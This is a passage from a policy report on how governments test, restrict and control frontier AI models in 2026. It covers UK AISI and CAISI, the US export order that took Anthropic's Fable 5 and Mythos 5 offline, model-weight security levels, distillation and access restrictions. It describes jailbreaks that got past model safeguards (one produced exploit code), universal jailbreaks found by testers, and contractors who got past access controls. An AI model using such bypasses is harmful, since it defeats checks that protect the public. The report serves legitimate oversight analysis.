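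If the US only wants to test models first, British testers can still test them afterwards, but the US review takes up time before release and may leave them a few days or none. UK AISI lost its pre-release access without losing any money or staff. It is the best-funded government AI body in the world, according to Bloomberg, but it still depends on foreign companies and their government being willing to share access.

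Access can also be uneven within a government. IFP reports that the US agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure against cyberattacks didn't have access to Mythos weeks after its release, while other parts of the government did.

### Changes at CAISI in 2026

While the United States was claiming first access, it was weakening its testing body, CAISI. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, The Washington Post reported that officials acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman, the head of CAISI's parent institute, then became acting director. In November the centre still had no permanent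 head.

In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Budd raised the reported ban with two White House officials in his *CAISI Letter* (2026), noting that it came soon after the June executive order. That order gave tasks to the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence. Some officials thought the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal.

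By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told AP anonymously that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politicians alter or suppress findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

AI progress didn't force any of these changes on the government, so CAISI's weakness in 2026 is poor evidence that public institutions can't develop the necessary expertise. It is good evidence that a government can waste the expertise it has. Transformer wrote in July that CAISI was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who has since left.

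### What the institutes have found

UK AISI's work is the best evidence against the claim that public institutions lack the means. OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 lists several vulnerabilities that the institute found, as does Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable. This documentation is more convincing than a minister's statement in March, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the institute had found a large number of vulnerabilities, because a company has little reason to credit outsiders with finding flaws that don't exist. It shows that a public body can find problems in some of the world's best models, but not how many it missed.

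The institute's results have also reached businesses that can use them. About a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* warned companies that UK AISI had found the model substantially better at cyberattacks than any it had assessed before. This was fast for a government department, and was possible because the testers already had access to the model.

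The OpenAI and Anthropic documents that credit UK AISI list no vulnerabilities found by CAISI. Transformer takes this to mean that the British institute is better at finding them. CAISI may also be reporting flaws to companies privately, or the companies may have agreed not to mention its findings. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because CAISI's own reports are now secret.

Finding a problem also helps little if decision-makers don't ask about it. CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the government's June order took it offline, yet Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome. Bailey (2026) writes in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* that the flaw that reportedly prompted the order also existed in weaker models that had been public since October 2025. If so, officials needed to know whether the danger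 was new, and they employed people who could probably have told them.

### Where the expertise should sit

Kratsios wants CAISI to attract talented people for temporary "tours of duty". NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* already invites outside experts to join the centre as employees or guest researchers. IFP suggests higher pay for senior staff, staff loans from other institutions, and a foundation through which companies and charities could support the centre's work. IFP considers the loans useful but too piecemeal to staff even a basic version of CAISI.

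Short postings would bring in people who know how the newest models work, but many of them would come from the companies that CAISI tests and might hope to go back. Even an honest evaluator may hesitate to write a damning report about OpenAI if they expect to apply for a job there next year. A foundation funded by industry carries a similar risk. Yet excluding everyone with such ties would rule out many of the best candidates, as the removal of Burns shows. Several of UK AISI's leaders have held senior posts at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Longer contracts and a ban on assessing recent employers would probably work better than a ban on hiring from the industry.

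Recruiters also have to persuade people that the jobs will last. At a House hearing that PYMNTS covered, members asked how the government could recruit technologists after firing others in 2025 and criticised a proposed $325 million cut to the agency that houses CAISI.

Governments could also rely on private evaluators. One draft bill would have CAISI license independent organisations to audit frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. In a voluntary accord of September 2026, leading developers promised to work with independent auditors, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

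Private evaluators can pay market salaries and hire quickly. But AP points out that developers can limit the access of the evaluators they work with, or drop them. An auditor that depends on a few large customers has a reason to avoid upsetting them. Licensing would help only if the government could recognise a bad audit, which would require some of the same experts it was trying to do without. Private evaluation can therefore reduce the number of public testers a country needs, but the country would still need some.

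The third proposal is to move the work closer to the national security agencies, and the United States is heading that way. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to Energy, War or State. They argue, reasonably, that Commerce exists to promote economic growth and may be reluctant to accept that a profitable model is unsafe. Energy already has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Bailey would rather fund CAISI properly and connect it directly to the security agencies.

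The main danger is secrecy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that treating AI safety as a national security matter pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The June order calls for a classified process to decide which models count as frontier models, so a developer may not know the threshold, and outside scientists can't check whether it makes sense.

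Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a detailed report on how a model helps to build a weapon would also help to build one. But an institute can work with intelligence agencies and still publish. UK AISI publishes research on frontier models, although it works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and has had a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, as interim director. Its accountability to Parliament is less impressive. In a letter of 7 September, the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for a confirmation.

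## Legal powers, and the order that took two models offline

Testers can report a dangerous flaw, but someone else needs the legal power to act on it. In June 2026 the US government used a power Congress had written for exports, and within a day it got Anthropic to withdraw two hosted models that the company considered safe to offer.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Fable, the version open to the public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times in advance and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Another told Reuters that the government had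 helped test Fable and approved its release (published by iTnews as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, told Anthropic about it. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies also called senior officials by Friday morning.

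Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the deadline. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

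The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which carries Bloomberg's report, quotes the letter. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, with criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. It did not order a shutdown. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the requirement covered a French engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Paris, and it included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

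Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable the models for every customer to be sure of complying. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Even a good check at login would have missed some people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that many customers had built the models into their own software, which sends requests automatically. A foreign employee could use Fable through such a tool without logging in to Anthropic.

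### What the government said its reason was

Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic little to respond to. He warned of an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, wording that closely follows the regulation he relied on. According to Bloomberg, he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence about the jailbreak.

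The jailbreak of Fable also doesn't explain why Mythos was taken offline, since Mythos had fewer safeguards to bypass. An earlier dispute over Chinese access to Mythos explains this better. The White House had threatened export controls about two weeks earlier, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to the model. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One of them was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Press reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which denies any such link. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also quotes a source as saying that suspected Chinese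 access was part of the reason.

Amazon's researchers had used the jailbreak to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

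Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders largely agreed. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

The administration also had a reasonable complaint. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that it would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem. Officials had only hours to judge a technical claim from a company that had spent months warning about the dangers of Mythos. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus says that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition shouldn't be surprised when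 a government believes it.

Some observers suspected that the June order was revenge against Anthropic. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models because it refused to accept Pentagon contract terms that would have allowed the models to be used in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Lutnick did not give his evidence, which would have helped Ball and others judge the order.

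### What changed before the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can currently build.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented, allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his letter. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable stayed offline until Anthropic restored it on 1 July, the day after the Commerce Department lifted the whole order.

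The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful. Anthropic trained it to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report and says it blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old ones, it is hard to see what justified a worldwide ban, unless officials were mainly worried about who had access to Mythos.

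Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It and other companies began drafting a scale that would rate a jailbreak's severity by what an attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack the technique works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Officials could have used such a scale on 12 June. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing that other models didn't already offer, so it would have scored very low on the first criterion.

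Officials accepted less than they had reportedly demanded. Anthropic still says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible and that it expects people to find more jailbreaks.

### How much control this was

The order can be seen as a success because the government needed no new law, no judge and no engineers of its own, and less than five hours after the letter nobody outside Anthropic could use either model. Colgan and colleagues found that cutting the power to an escaped AI system would take far longer. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI hadn't received an export order. One person told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime".

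The order was also poorly targeted. Jimmy Goodrich, who generally favours export controls on advanced AI, complained in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* that the order even barred Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research. American organisations that used Mythos 5 to defend critical infrastructure lost it for two weeks, an odd result if the danger was that attackers might get hold of a powerful hacking tool.

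If Anthropic's account of the 1 p.m. call is right, officials had asked it to take both models down for everyone, so shutting out Americans was not entirely an accident. Export law doesn't let the Commerce Secretary forbid a company to serve Americans at home, so he banned it from serving foreigners. Anthropic couldn't tell the two apart, so it shut off access for everyone. The order worked as well as it did partly because Anthropic had no reliable nationality check. With one, it could have kept Fable running for Americans, and an American criminal could have gone on using the jailbreak. As developers add these checks, future orders will become less disruptive but also less complete.

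The legal basis was also weak. The law firm Mayer Brown describes it in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq. Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which lets the department tell a single company that it needs a licence without first making a general rule. He cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another in the export regulations that requires licences where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

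Both provisions assume that something leaves the country or passes into foreign hands. Fable's users received answers, while the weights stayed on servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill now in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks that authority. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published code as protected speech.

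Anthropic complied anyway. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the export statute (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). The department lifted the order a week later, so the courts may never settle the question. Next time, a developer that expects to win could refuse to comply and ask a judge for an injunction, and the shutdown might then take weeks or never happen.

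Even a legal version of the order would only have restricted access. Anthropic's American employees could presumably have kept using both models internally, and the order didn't stop Anthropic from training the next one. A ban on serving foreign customers also wouldn't have stopped the Hugging Face attack a month later, which came from unreleased models.

The June case is therefore good evidence that the US government can quickly withdraw a hosted model from public use if the developer is within its reach and complies. It is much weaker evidence of broader control, because officials learned of the problem from a phone call and had no lawful way to order the narrow fix that eventually satisfied them. They could only make the alternative bad enough that Anthropic would offer the fix itself.

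### American powers since June

Ten days before the letter, Trump had issued Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary 30-day review and a clearinghouse where agencies and companies share information about software vulnerabilities. The think tank CEPA writes that the export controls turned voluntary review into required oversight, and that the White House called them "a last resort". An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration first. The executive order contains no such requirement, and nobody has to publish how such a review works or what would make a model fail it.

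OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in late June, calling this a short-term step while it worked with officials on the order's framework and a "repeatable process" for later models. By September the review had become routine, though its legal basis was still a voluntary framework, and it also relied on companies remembering what had happened to Anthropic.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he didn't mind extensive safety tests but disliked "the government picking the customers". His worry is fair, because informal approval lets officials favour a friendly company without having to explain themselves to a court, although it also lets them act quickly on a new danger.

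The White House Accord of 29 September, which promises independent audits, is also voluntary, so a developer that ignored it would embarrass itself but break no law. Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force has a 120-day deadline that ends in early 2027. It may settle which agency decides in the next emergency, which would be useful because the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the White House and the National Security Agency all took part in June. But coordination can't create a power that none of the agencies has. Congress would have to create it, and the shutdown bills there are still only proposals.

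American states can also act. California has sued OpenAI, and under SB 53 its attorney general can ask a court to fine a frontier developer up to $1 million per violation. Lawsuits let both sides present evidence, an opportunity Anthropic would have welcomed in June. But they are far too slow to stop an attack in progress, and $1 million is very little for companies that raise tens of billions.

### The EU, China and Britain

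Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. This gives it, at least on paper, most of what Lutnick lacked.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and other information from the developer |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access through the developer's interface or to the source code |
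| 93 | Request compliance or safety measures, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

If Amazon had reported the Fable jailbreak to the European Commission under these rules, the Commission could have asked Anthropic for its test results, checked the safeguards and requested a better classifier. Article 93 also lets the Commission hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first and make any resulting promises binding, whereas Anthropic made its promises in June in a blog post.

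The Commission would probably have been slower, though. It can request safety measures only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Oddly, the Act doesn't attach this condition to the harsher step of withdrawing a model, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Even then, the Commission asks the developer to act. If the developer refuses, the Commission's main sanction is a fine, which doesn't take the model offline. Before imposing one, it has to share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. A company with €20 billion in revenue would risk a fine of up to €600 million, which is enough to make most managers comply.

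The Commission's powers also end at the EU's borders and mostly cover models on the European market. A company could withdraw a model from Europe and keep using it everywhere else. The exemption for research and testing before release would still cause problems in a case like the Hugging Face one. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

China checks generative AI services before release. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots. Officials can demand an explanation of the training data and of how a model works, have a service suspended, and have foreign services blocked. A Chinese official faced with the Fable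 jailbreak could therefore have had the service suspended without treating an answer to a question as an export.

The Chinese tests mostly concern what a model says. A 2024 technical standard requires developers to draw at least 1,000 test questions about risks such as subversion, discrimination and privacy violations, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A model could do well on this test and still be very good at breaking into computers. The 2023 rules also exempt research and internal use that companies don't offer to the Chinese public, which leaves a gap similar to the one in the European rules. The filing rules don't give Chinese officials any way to recall DeepSeek's R1.

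Britain has no law on frontier AI. A minister might try to stretch older powers, such as those in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows emergency regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. But it requires an emergency that threatens serious damage, so a jailbreak that had hurt nobody might not qualify. The regulations also lapse after 30 days.

More legislation wouldn't have given the UK government much say in June either. UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, but British customers still lost access to the model because of a US government order. If ministers had wanted access restored for Britain's cyber defenders, they could only have asked for it.

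## Protection of model weights and control over who may use a model

The June order took Fable offline because, as far as anyone knows, every copy of its weights was on computers run by Anthropic or its cloud providers. If thieves had already copied the weights, they would have gone on using the model after Anthropic complied. They could also have retrained it to remove its safeguards, and Anthropic would not have seen what they asked it.

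A government still has some options against thieves. Large models need expensive computers, which police can seize if they can find them and the host country cooperates. But someone has to notice the theft first. Unlike a company that publishes its weights, a spy agency would keep its copy secret. RAND, an American think tank, warned in 2024 that most intrusions by sophisticated hacking groups go undiscovered for years.

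The warning comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which also mentions at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta's LLaMA is the best-known example of a leaked model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum.

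### RAND's five security levels

Nevo and colleagues sort attackers by capability and define a security level (SL) for each group. A developer at a given level can probably stop the corresponding group and has also adopted the measures of every lower level.

| Level | Attacker | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, standard commercial security products |
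| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, approval by more than one person, searches for hidden devices |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their routine operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights during use, four independent layers of security |
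| SL5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of security |

Nevo and colleagues identify about 38 ways to steal model weights, of which about a dozen are probably available only to states. An attacker needs only one, so a developer gains little from guarding its data centre well if it leaves a copy of the weights on a researcher's laptop.

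Limiting how much data can leave a network slows the theft of model weights because the weights are so large. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and no more than 50 gigabytes a day can leave the network that holds them. Thieves inside the network would need 20 days to copy everything, which gives the developer time to notice. The answers sent to one customer contain little data, but a popular service sends out a great many of them. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about whether such limits work and whether legitimate users could tolerate them.

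They disagreed even more about the top levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo and colleagues suggested that the missing measures might take five years to develop.

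*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of a standard from a non-profit task force. The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. The draft assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It concentrates on whatever takes longest, such as buildings and chips. Makers of commercial AI chips, for example, don't design their protections to withstand physical attacks on the hardware.

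The task force mainly has in mind a company that is close to automating AI research, which OpenAI expects to do by 2028. The protection may therefore arrive at about the same time as the models that need it most, or a year too late. Six months is also a long wait for a developer that has just learned of a planned theft, so someone would have to decide well before an emergency.

Governments could help with some of these protections. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without the state's powers and information. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top security level. This kind of readiness requires no new power to stop a model, and developers have reason to want it too.

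### What developers claim and what outsiders have checked

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections that it said were aimed at non-state attackers. They included limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorise sensitive access. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), the company's report specifies that the protections cover criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new methods of attack. This is roughly SL3 without protection against the most capable insiders.

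Anthropic also says that no frontier developer can currently withstand such states. OpenAI sounds more confident in CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, where it describes a security programme "designed to protect against" attackers up to and including nation states. Both companies could be right, since a programme can be designed to stop an attacker and still fail to do so.

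Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends level 2 for models that could seriously help with cyber or biological attacks, and level 3 or 4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Anthropic's revised policy includes level 4 (SL4) in its recommendations for the industry, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. That is one level above what the company claims for itself. The security that developers recommend may be quite different from what they have built.

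Outsiders have published very little that would settle the matter. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers AI research rather than weight security. Since April, Anthropic's policy has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, request outside reviews of these reports. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the trust had not requested one by the time the August report came out.

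The August report lists ten controls on the weights. As rud.is points out, Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them and didn't identify which six. Readers can therefore learn that the company requires two people to approve access to the weights, but not whether that requirement can be bypassed. Anthropic has a good reason for this, since a published list of weaknesses would help attackers. But the same secrecy prevents the public from checking whether a company's protections are as good as its report makes them sound.

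An inspector with access to the confidential details could tell the difference. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can now ask developers of the riskiest models how they secure the models and their physical infrastructure, but it still receives only the developer's own account. Testing whether a limit on outgoing data works requires trying to get past it, and the Commission's power to evaluate models may not include breaking into a company's network.

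Governments might not hear about a theft of model weights. Under California's SB 53, such a theft is a reportable critical incident only if it results in death or injury. Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical incident. This rule is better because officials could learn of a theft before anyone got hurt.

### Espionage and copying

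On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Employees had found the device on 30 September in a USB port on the back of a television, about two days after he allegedly put it there. He had used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms and where executives met, according to the criminal complaint, as reported by CBS News. On 5 October security staff allegedly found a similar device in his bag.

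These are allegations, and the charge is narrower than some of the commentary on it. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations, and that the complaint doesn't explain what he wanted to do with the recordings. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

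An eavesdropper can't steal a model's weights but can learn how to build the next model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply RAND's approach to such research secrets and find 44 ways to steal them. Limiting outgoing data doesn't protect secrets that fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. The main remedy is to limit what each employee knows to what the job requires. Against the most capable states, a company might also have to restrict travel, remote work and communication, which would be hard to get researchers to accept when they can easily find another job.

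American prosecutors have brought a more serious case over secrets of this kind. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* announced seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft against a Google engineer accused of planning to steal the company's AI technology.

Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything from the developer's computers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a usage limit on each account would probably have allowed most of the exchanges.

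Anthropic now counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker obtains roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to really improve a model's performance on high-risk tasks such as hacking. Even at 100 kilobytes each, 10,000 transcripts total one gigabyte, a thousandth of the size of the hypothetical model above, and a customer could download that much openly.

Anthropic's defence is to withhold the most instructive part of the output. Customers see a summary of the model's reasoning, and a smaller model paraphrases much of the text that Claude writes between tool uses. To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on the altered transcripts. rud.is reports that these models gained clearly less in programming and hacking, while the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them. They protected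 only Fable 5 in mid-July, when the report's coverage ends.

Anthropic expects the incentive to steal model weights to grow as it blocks easier ways to copy its models' abilities, such as distillation. A developer that restricts distillation should therefore strengthen its weight security at the same time.

### Who may use a hosted model

Most people who misuse AI do not need to steal a model, because they can open an account. Developers can check who their users are, reserve the most dangerous abilities for people they trust, and block harmful requests from everyone else.

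Identity checks are still fairly weak. The June order showed that Anthropic could not reliably tell Americans from foreigners, and the accounts in the distillation case were fraudulent. Attackers can also misuse genuine accounts. Anthropic says it has seen them use a customer's compromised account against that customer, and that it caught several such attacks only by comparing many requests over time.

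Anthropic initially limited access to its most capable hacking models. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations under a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* names Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia among them. In biology, blocking software can also obstruct legitimate research. Anthropic said in 2025 that it exempted some users after manually checking whether their organisations were legitimate, followed its policies and had good information security.

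An opinion piece in UN Today objects that a private company chose the users of Mythos without a mandate from any government. The US government has since become involved in such choices, but this hasn't helped other governments much. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco and the security company Dragos kept their access to the preview version after a US order in June, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access.

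Restricted access also failed in its first month. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform, obtained a digital key and used models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The Next Web reports that Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or reached customer data. The fast response is reassuring, but Anthropic had vetted the companies on its access list, and the unauthorized use came from its own suppliers' staff.

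A longer failure came to light at about the same time. From May 2025 to April 2026, the software that blocks help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where outside workers talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to models this way and produced around 133 million exchanges. A single setting had turned off both the blocking and the record of what it would have blocked.

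Anthropic later had another model search the transcripts. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, but all except 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still acknowledges that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that the discovery makes it more likely that it has similar problems it doesn't know about. A government that relies on restricted access should ask about such settings, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ only in how much the surrounding software blocks.

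#### How well safeguards hold up

UK AISI has tested many developers' blocking software. In December 2025, it reported that its experts had found a universal jailbreak, which works across a range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. But these jailbreaks had become much harder to find. For biological misuse, finding one took about 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

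A model that takes seven hours of expert work to break will deter a curious teenager and many criminals, but is very unlikely to deter an intelligence agency. The time needed also gives the developer more chances to notice the attempts and close the account. The improvement depended on the work of particular developers, so a government can't assume that the next model from a different company will be as hard to break.

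In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes cyber operations from December 2025 to August 2026, all of which used its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The company found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. This is encouraging, but Fable had been public for less than three months, only selected organisations could use Mythos, and a developer can report only the misuse it detects.

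### Whether a lead of a few months is worth protecting

Protecting model weights and restricting access may seem pointless if anyone can download a similar model soon afterwards. In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. Two months later UK AISI put the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates predate Mythos. In an editorial republished by Mint after the June order ended, The Economist wrote that the Chinese model GLM 5.2 already matched the best American models of the previous generation. It added that chip shortages and the crackdown on distillation might delay a Chinese equivalent of Mythos by "months, or a year at most".

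When capability grows this fast, a lag of a few months is a large gap. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every four months, a model three months behind the leader can manage tasks about 60% as long, and a model eight months behind only a quarter as long. Average lags can also hide differences between skills. Anthropic's own tests on simulated intelligence and weapons tasks typically placed open-weight models between its Sonnet and Mythos-class models, though often still at a worrying level. According to rud.is, by contrast, the open-weight GLM 5.3 is as capable as Mythos.

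Another problem with the objection is that the lag exists partly because developers keep their weights secret. A thief who took the weights of the best model would catch up that day. If the developer was still using that model only internally, the thief would be ahead of everything on the market. Published estimates of the lag don't account for this, since they compare models that people outside the company can test.

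The value of a delay depends on what defenders do with it. The Next Web reports that Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical software flaws in a month. If software makers fix these flaws and customers install the updates, attackers who get a similar model six months later will find far fewer ways in. Hospitals and small businesses often update slowly, so they will benefit less. A delay of months gives even less protection against biological weapons, because new vaccines and better ventilation usually take years.

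The Economist opposes holding models back indefinitely. It argues that societies adapt best to gradual improvements, and that the few people with access to several generations of restricted models would gain great power. It prefers a period of evaluation followed by a staggered release, starting with trusted institutions. Under that plan, a government needs the weights of each new model to stay secret for only a few months, but this includes models whose developers can't yet keep out a determined state.

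## Keeping AI agents within their permitted limits

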